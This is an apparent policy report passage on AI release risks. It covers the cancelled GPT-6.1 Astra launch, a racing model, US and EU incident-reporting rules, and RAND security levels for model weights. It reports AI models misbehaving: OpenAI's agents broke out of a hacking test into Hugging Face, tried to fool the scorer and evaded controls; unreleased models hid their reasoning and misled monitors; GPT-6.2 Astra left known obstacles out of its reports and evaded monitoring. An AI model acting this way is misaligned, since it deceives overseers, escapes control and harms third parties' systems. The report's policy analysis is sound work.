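None of the framework's thresholds required this decision. They measure whether a model could cause severe harm, and a model can be dishonest without being any better at hacking. The cancellation fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch. Pearl thought OpenAI deserved credit for not shipping a faulty product. Cancelling was easier because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so customers lost only an upgrade.

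OpenAI has not published a level of dishonesty at which it would cancel a release. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better at evading monitoring in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been more honest than the cancelled version, but without a published threshold, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both.

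### The pressure against waiting

A developer that delays a model bears the disadvantages itself, while everyone shares the benefit of greater safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this problem mathematically as a race between several teams to create the first transformative AI.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

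Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can win by choosing just under 0.4, for an expected value of almost 0.4. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team cuts its precautions and overtakes. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.4. The second team could then win only with a safety level below 0.2, and letting the leader win would be worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake.

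The leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Both teams would be better off if the leader took every precaution and the other team held back, but neither can rely on the other to do so. If the lead were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

More rivals and more information can each increase the danger. The table shows the average chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

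| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% |

When more teams compete, each has a smaller chance of winning and so more reason to take risks. Information about competitors' progress also increases the risk, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This is awkward for AI policy because publishing test results helps outsiders judge a release but also lets rivals see how close the race is.

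Several of the model's assumptions do not fit Astra. The model's race ends when one team wins, but OpenAI was planning Astra's successor within weeks of the launch. The teams choose their precautions once, while OpenAI can strengthen a hosted AI system's safeguards later or withdraw it. Safety only slows a team down in the model, but in practice it can also help a company keep customers and staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The model also has no government or agreement that could restrain every team at once.

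These differences suggest that the model overestimates the pressure against delaying a public release by a few weeks. The model probably fits decisions about training better. If AI systems help to build their successors, a company that stops training may fall further behind every month, while one that only delays a launch can keep using its best AI system internally.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic said in August

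Anthropic had used a similar argument in February, when it withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Axios reported that the company's revised policy warned that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections. This is a serious argument, but any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use it, and most developers probably believe that.

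Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on 14 August and said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down. Sam Altman said the company had always intended to act if its models' abilities outpaced its safety work, and admitted that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Axios noted that this reversed the companies' usual public roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious.

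The practical difference between OpenAI and Anthropic was smaller. OpenAI paused some of its work and continued the rest. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed Model 2, a model noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, and said it had no plans to release it. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many experimental versions that it never intended to sell, so this was not a cancelled launch like GPT-6.1 Astra. Its staff also used the model heavily for coding and other work, so keeping it from the public removed only some of the risk.

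Both companies had strong commercial reasons to continue, as they were preparing share offerings that might break records, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's pause and argued that developers should take as long as they needed to meet a reasonable standard of safety. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly thought they could not slow down safely on their own and wanted governments, rivals or other institutions to impose limits on everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* would predict this, because a limit on every team lets each take precautions without falling behind.

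### The November warnings

On 24 November many news outlets reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. These stories came from a single Axios report, which cited more than two dozen sources. The articles repeating that report add no further evidence.

In IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, the sources described internal models that concealed how they had reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. They said the models had sometimes been difficult or impossible to control during tests. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* added that some of the insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Some also feared that executives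 would put profit first.

The sources were anonymous, and the public cannot examine the models they described. The two dozen people familiar with internal discussions may not represent the staff of two large companies, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. But the central claim is plausible, because OpenAI had already published similar findings about Astra, a less advanced model that was easier for outsiders to study.

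OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026). Anthropic's point is correct, as Hugging Face's experience shows. It is also a reason to take the employees' more radical proposal seriously, because a company that cannot control a model in its own tests gains only limited protection by not selling it.

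## New York, California and the EU: which incidents must be reported

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill that would have required AI developers to report an accidental release of a frontier model's weights, even if it hurt nobody. The governor then negotiated a narrower version, which requires a report of a leak only if it causes death or bodily injury. California's law has the same condition. Neither state's current law would require a report of the Hugging Face intrusion or of the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview.

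### How New York's wording changed

An early print of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), published by the New York State Senate, listed the "inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights" among the safety incidents that large developers had to report. The version that passed kept those words, according to National Law Review. The list also included unauthorised use of a model, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. These incidents counted even if no harm had occurred, but only if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", which the early print defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

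Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a chapter amendment, a second law that changes the first. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) described this process as an alternative to a veto. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's final text of the act covers unauthorised access to model weights only when it "results in death or bodily injury".

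Much of the new text came from California's SB 53, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Matching definitions make it easier for companies to comply in both states. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Berman and Oberfield thought the governor also wanted to soften companies' liability.

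California's legislators had added the injury condition a few months earlier. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", partly by limiting some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it, and Anthropic supported it. It is unclear which group asked for the injury condition.

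The committee's analysis also described incident reporting as a way to find potential harms before they become catastrophes. The injury condition works against that aim, because a leak becomes reportable only after it has hurt someone.

### What the two states require

California and New York both require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that causes death or bodily injury;
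- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

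The table compares New York's rules with those in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation.

| | California | New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
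| Who receives normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer requests and the office accepts |
| Annual summary of incidents, without company names | From 2027 | From 2028 |

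New York's deadline is shorter and can start earlier. A company with good reason to believe that someone has stolen its weights cannot wait for a long investigation to confirm it, although neither law requires a report unless the theft also injured someone.

New York and California could learn about a dangerous model before its release mainly through developers' summaries of internal risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must summarise any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public, but both states now keep the summaries confidential. The summaries also depend on what the company has noticed. In early July 2026, OpenAI's leaders did not realise how extensively their agents were cooperating, so an honest summary written then could have reassured the states.

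Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. IT之家 reported a disclosure by Anthropic's chief scientist that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below this level. A serious accident with one of those models might therefore not require a report. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

### The EU's rules

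The EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike the American definitions, this one does not require deaths, injuries or $1 billion in damage.

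The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply, gives specific deadlines for a first report.

| Incident | Deadline after the developer learns its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including removal of the weights by a thief or by the model itself | 5 days |
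| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code therefore treats the loss of weights as a security problem in its own right. But the Act defines a serious incident by a list of harms, so a developer could argue that a leak with no known victims doesn't qualify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused.

The EU also covers more models. As the California committee noted, the Act by default treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and regulators can also consider other criteria.

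### Three events under these rules

The table applies the definitions to three events as if each law had been in force and had covered the model involved. The EU column is the least certain because it depends on how regulators interpret the Code.

| Event | California and New York's final law | New York's bill as passed in June 2025 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights leak and nobody is injured | No | Yes, if the leak showed an increased risk of critical harm | Probably, within 5 days |
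| Outsiders use Mythos Preview | No | Possibly | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No | Probably | Unclear |

In New York and California, whether a leak that has not yet hurt anyone must be reported depends on the words "death or bodily injury". Someone might use stolen weights to hurt people months later, but investigators would then have to connect the injury to that theft. By then the thief could have made many copies. An immediate report could at least have let the government warn likely targets and look for the thief.

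**The Mythos Preview intrusion.** The states' clause on unauthorised access covers only a model's weights, which the intruders reportedly did not obtain, so it would not have applied even if they had used the model to injure someone. New York's original list did include unauthorised use, but Anthropic could have argued that building simple websites was no evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A regulator could have answered that outsiders had got past the main protection on a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Under the EU's Code, reporting would depend on whether a contractor's lapse was a serious cybersecurity breach.

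Jonathan Snow, a senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The clause on deception comes closest, because the agents tried to fool the test's scorer and got around OpenAI's controls. The clause exempts only tests designed to produce deception against the developer. OpenAI could argue that the exception applies because the agents were taking a hacking test, but that test measured whether models could exploit software flaws. Whether the clause covers the incident would then depend on whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI also thought that OpenAI might have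 had no legal duty to disclose the attack, but cautioned that some crucial information was not public (LawAI).

New York's original wording fits the case much better, since the agents were acting on their own in a way no user had requested. In the EU, the Act is harder to apply because it exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. The prototype behind most of the attack never reached the market, but OpenAI was launching the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, that same week.

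California could still act without a reporting duty. On 16 November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion, alleging that its failure to secure and monitor its tests was a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had found.

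The public learned the details of the attack from OpenAI and the researchers it invited in. If companies face lawsuits over their accidents only when they disclose them, they have a reason not to disclose. A legal duty to report accidents would counter this by making it risky to hide them as well.

### The case for reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The best argument for reporting near misses is that OpenAI had several before its agents reached Hugging Face. The table shows when reports on two of these near misses would have been due if a law had covered them.

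| Warning | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden internet access, about 26 May | About 29 May | About 10 June |
| Agents probing OpenAI's network, 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |

The breach began on 11 July. Under either the 72-hour or the 15-day deadline, a report on the May warning would have been due at least a month earlier. A report on the June warning would have been due 11 days before the breach began under the 72-hour deadline, and one day after it began under the 15-day deadline.

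A report would probably have helped most inside OpenAI, where staff saw the problem but leaders did not grasp it. A company's lawyers and executives are likely to read a report that it must send to a regulator within three days. The report would not have stopped the test by itself. The states' reporting rules do not give the offices that receive reports the power to order a halt, and officials might not have understood the warning either.

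Reports can also help other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of the news about Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If regulators had shared an anonymous summary of OpenAI's earlier warnings, other developers might have checked their own tests in June.

### The case against

Near misses are common and hard to define. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a model that tries to visit a forbidden web address may pose no danger. If companies had to report every such event, a small state office could miss the serious reports among the many trivial ones.

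A reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged this after the Hugging Face attack, but any company's lawyers would have more reason to do so if each discovery created a legal obligation and possibly a lawsuit. Detailed reports could also help attackers if they leaked and described security holes that the company had not yet fixed.

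These are good arguments against reporting everything, but they are weak for the loss of weights. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, so reports would probably be rare. The event is also fairly easy to define, and nobody can reverse it. California and New York could remove the injury condition for weights without creating too much paperwork.

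A sensible rule for escapes from tests might require developers to report promptly when a model reaches the internet or another organisation's systems without permission. Developers could include lesser events in the confidential summaries they already have to file. Confidentiality would reduce the risk of leaks and lawsuits, but developers should directly tell people whose systems a model has entered. The states' incident-reporting rules do not require them to do so.

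Two bills in Congress would cover more near misses. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July, copies most of California's definition but drops the injury condition for both unauthorised access to weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reads this as requiring a report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its test sandbox. It also argues that no networked environment is completely secure, which suggests such reports could be frequent. The bill would not clearly cover the Mythos Preview intrusion, because it too refers to access to weights, not use of the model.

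The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require companies to report incidents including attempts to steal model weights, if they had a credible chance of success, and models' attempts to evade oversight. Companies would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious cases, according to PYMNTS.

In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would address the gap in monitoring that the Hugging Face attack exposed, but monitoring helps outsiders only if the company also has to tell someone what it finds.

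### Government and military activity

The California and New York laws and the FRONTIER Act all exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk. If the US military lawfully used a frontier model in an operation that killed more than 50 people, those deaths would not count as harm from a catastrophic risk.

The exclusion does not cover unlawful activity. It is also part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control do not use. If the armed forces lost control of a frontier model and it killed someone, the developer might therefore still have to report the incident. Nobody appears to have tested this reading in court, and secrecy rules could prevent the developer from learning what happened.

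The EU's exclusion is broader. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates them. The Act justifies this on the grounds that member states remain responsible for their own national security and that international law is a more suitable way to regulate warfare. A system that also has civilian uses is still covered for those uses.

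There are sensible reasons to keep battlefield information out of a civilian reporting system. But official counts of AI incidents will then leave out most military harm, so a low count would not show that military AI is safe.

### The White House Accord and testing before release

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page, voluntary agreement with four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both.

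On 3 December the White House announced dates for these commitments. Stan (2026) summarised them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

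The controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is relevant to the Hugging Face attack, because an outside auditor might have asked why OpenAI did not run its monitors on hacking tests. But Stan noted that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work, and the companies are free to ignore the deadlines.

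None of the Accord's four commitments sets a condition for releasing a model, so a company could keep all four and still release a model that its auditor considered unsafe. The commitments also do not require companies to report incidents to the government or the public.

The closest federal policy on testing before release is still Trump's executive order of June 2026, which encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure early access to models. Earlier drafts set 90 days of early access instead of 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September, a coalition of organisations asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing models so that Congress and the public could examine it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The order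 is voluntary, but the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Claude Fable 5 gave companies a strong reason to cooperate.

A law Illinois passed in 2026 goes further than California's and New York's by requiring outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have gone further still by prohibiting large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have made some premature releases illegal, although courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

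The final RAISE Act has no such ban. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Neither law specifies which tests to run or what result is good enough, so a developer could publish a worrying assessment and launch the model the same day.

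## How safety and security researchers classify the risk

Researchers usually classify AI risks by cause, whereas lawmakers define AI incidents mainly by the harm that follows. A release can go wrong because of a careless employee, a thief, a hurried executive or a model that acts outside its limits. Most researchers therefore divide accidental and premature release among broader categories instead of treating it as a single risk, and the category affects which remedy they recommend.

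### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019 analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse, in which people use AI unethically, and accidents, in which AI systems behave in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division covers only the last step before harm. They added structural causes, which are the incentives and competitive pressures that lead even competent, well-meaning people to take risks.

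Researchers cite a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car as an example. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

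On this view, a cause is structural if changing any one person's actions would have left the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such causes to the steepness of a slope before an avalanche. Asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche.

Structural causes, such as competition between companies, help explain premature launches. Families suing OpenAI allege that it cut short GPT-4o's safety testing in 2024 to launch before a Google event. If that is true, another chief executive facing the same rival might have done the same, and a rule binding both companies would help more than replacing one person.

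Leaks fit this scheme less well. LLaMA worked as Meta intended, but on the computers of people who were not supposed to have it. The leak was not an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because the fault lay in how Meta shared the files, not in how the model behaved. The word "accident" is also awkward because some people take it to mean that nobody was to blame, while most of the accidents in AI companies so far have involved a decision that someone could reasonably criticise.

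### Sources of risk and accountability

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, competition between companies or countries (the "AI race"), organisational failures, and "rogue" AIs that people cannot control. It puts leaks and thefts under organisational failures, along with neglecting safety research and suppressing employees' concerns.

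But release also appears in their other categories. In the AI race, competition can push a company to launch an unsafe model. Under malicious use, they imagine a research team that publishes a biology model hoping to save lives, and someone else then uses it to make a weapon. For organisational failures they recommend audits, several layers of defence and better information security. For the AI race they mainly recommend regulation and international coordination. For malicious use they suggest restricting access to the most dangerous models and making developers legally liable.

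In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify harms to society by who is accountable. They ask a series of questions about the people who created the technology, and the first "no" determines the type of harm.

| Question about the creators | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group mainly accountable? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did they expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
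| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation (if yes, state weaponisation) |

Critch and Russell give a "lab leak" as an example of an impact that is bigger than expected. In one of their stories, a social media company generates hate speech to train a filter, then accidentally leaks the collection, and people who want to incite hatred reuse it. In another, a company tests an advice chatbot for six months and then lets anyone download it. The test did not include whole groups of friends, so the company never learned that people take the advice more seriously when their friends receive it too. After the release, many users leave their jobs or colleges together.

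Critch and Russell classify both the accidental leak and the chatbot's deliberate release as "bigger than expected", because their types depend on what the creators expected and intended, not on whether the creators authorised the release.

### Where the two schemes disagree

The table sorts the main cases by Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources of risk and by Critch and Russell's questions. Critch and Russell consider only harm to a whole society, and none of these cases has clearly caused that. The last column therefore shows where each case would probably belong if the harm had been much greater.

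| Case | By source of risk | By accountability |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak | Organisational failure | Bigger than expected |
| Publication of gpt-oss | Malicious use | Wilful indifference, read literally |
| GPT-4o update | Organisational failure, AI race or both | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference |
| Intrusion into Mythos Preview | Organisational failure | Bigger than expected |
| Launch of Fable 5 | Malicious use, AI race or both | Wilful indifference, read literally |
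| Hugging Face intrusion | Organisational failure and rogue AI | Bigger than expected |
| Launch of GPT-6 Astra | Malicious use, AI race and rogue AI | Wilful indifference, read literally |

The two schemes classify the GPT-4o update using different facts. Under Critch and Russell's questions, the classification depends on whether testers specifically warned managers about sycophancy, which is still in dispute. If they did, the managers knew of the risk, and the case moves from "worse than expected" to "wilful indifference". Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, it depends on why managers went ahead with the update. They may have been trying to keep users from going to competitors, or they may have trusted the test scores.

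The Hugging Face intrusion shows a gap in TASRA, Critch and Russell's scheme. They would probably classify it with the LLaMA leak, even though a person posted LLaMA's weights and OpenAI's agents broke out by themselves. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that TASRA does not take into account how many people, if any, were involved in causing a catastrophe. The difference matters for prevention because vetting researchers would do nothing to contain an agent.

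A bigger problem is that the scheme can give careful developers a harsher label than careless ones. Frontier companies expect their models to have a major impact, and they publish long reports on the risks. If such a model then causes great harm that the company did not intend, the scheme classifies the case as "wilful indifference", however many precautions the company took. A company that never looked for dangers could truthfully say it had expected none, and would get the milder label "worse than expected". Adding a question about whether the creators took reasonable precautions would largely solve this problem, and would also distinguish a premature launch from one that was merely risky.

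### Rating a risk on several scales

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids forcing each risk into one category by describing it along seven dimensions:

- **intent:** whether someone means to cause the harm;
- **competency:** whether the harm comes from the model's abilities or its failures;
- **entity:** whether people, AI or both cause it;
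- **polarity:** whether it involves one agent or the interaction of several;
- **linearity:** whether the causes form a simple chain or a web with feedback;
- **reach:** whether it affects mainly those directly involved or also outsiders;
- **order:** whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

Chin applies these to six catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, sudden loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. Accidental or premature release is not one of the six, which makes sense because a release is a step that can lead to several of these catastrophes, not a catastrophe itself.

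Chin rates the risk from weapons of mass destruction as intentional, caused by people, and dependent on a capable model. Chin also describes a sequence from a model with dangerous knowledge, to the release of a weapon, to mass casualties. If a company leaked the model by mistake, the leak would come near the start of this sequence, and a single rating for intent would not show that this step was accidental. Rating each step separately would show that better security could have prevented the leak, while only defences against the weapon could help later.

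The ratings also involve judgement. Chin rates the reach of these weapons as mainly limited to those directly involved, although most victims of a biological attack would have no connection to the model or the attacker.

### Security levels for model weights

Security researchers start with something valuable and ask who might attack it and how. The most influential work of this kind on AI is a report by the research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting model weights. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its day: LLaMA, and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024.

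RAND grouped attackers into five levels of ability, from amateurs to the most capable states. There are 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. RAND asked experts how feasible each method was for each group, then defined five security levels to match. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and each higher level includes the protections of the levels below it.

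| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Strong login rules; all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few people with access; software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their routine operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
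| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The number of layers matters because an attacker has to get through all of them. If an attacker has a 50% chance of defeating each layer, the chance of defeating two is 0.5^2, or 25%. With four it is about 6%, and with eight about 0.4%. But if only one such layer protects another copy of the weights, the attacker's chance of getting them rises to at least 50%. RAND therefore warned that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

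Because model weights are so large, limiting how fast data can leave can make stealing them much slower. A thief could copy DeepSeek v3's 1.3 terabytes in about 22 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need about 150 days at 100 kilobytes per second, which gives the company much longer to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

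RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six national security officials. The interviewees largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 required but disagreed about the highest levels. Some believed that SL3 protections would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted companies to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but others called this unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024.

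### What has followed since 2024

Developers have started to cite RAND's levels in their own safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined rules, apparently Google DeepMind's, that call for about SL2 once a model could help with weapons of mass destruction and recommend SL4 once it could automate much of AI research. The developer adopted RAND's goals but not its specific protections, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it has reached a level. The developer also said the whole industry would have to adopt SL4 together.

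In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of a standard for the highest security level, SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, imagine an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Companies would have to start preparing now, because secure buildings and specialised chips take years to produce.

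Under the draft, a company would develop, train and internally use its most important models on a network with no connection to the outside world. It would keep the weights in even more isolated areas, where only approved code could run. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

Their draft also treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but it does not yet include specific protections against this. Some of its general protections would still help. If OpenAI had run its hacking tests on a network with no outside connection, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face over the internet. Such isolation would hamper researchers considerably, because they would lose easy access to outside software and data.

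RAND has also extended its approach from weights to the techniques that make a model better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways in which an outsider could obtain these techniques. Someone can reveal one in a short conversation, so the paper recommends dividing knowledge among employees and limiting who sees the whole. A thief with only the techniques would still need data and computing power to build a model, but the original developer could not withdraw that model.

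### What the security approach leaves out

RAND's levels work best for theft because they give a company a specific asset to protect, a list of attackers and a way to judge its defences. They are much less useful for other kinds of release because RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It excludes the misuse of legitimate access to a hosted model, so it does not fully apply to the outsiders who used Mythos Preview without taking its weights.

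The levels also don't measure whether a launch is premature. OpenAI could have had perfect security in April 2025 and still released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, because its managers approved the launch. A company with SL5 protection could also choose to publish its weights. RAND acknowledged that protecting particular copies is pointless once the weights are public, and that the risks should inform a decision to publish them.

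Asking who might attack can still help with that decision. Zhang proposes that, before testing an open-weight model, developers describe possible misusers by their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. OpenAI did part of this for gpt-oss when it assumed a skilled group with millions of dollars to spend. A test designed around that group might miss the danger from thousands of less skilled people, who could do harm without training the model further. Zhang's profiles would make such assumptions explicit, but Zhang does not say how much risk a developer should accept.

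### Normal accidents

Other researchers draw on studies of industrial disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is tightly coupled when one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Small faults can then combine in ways nobody planned for.

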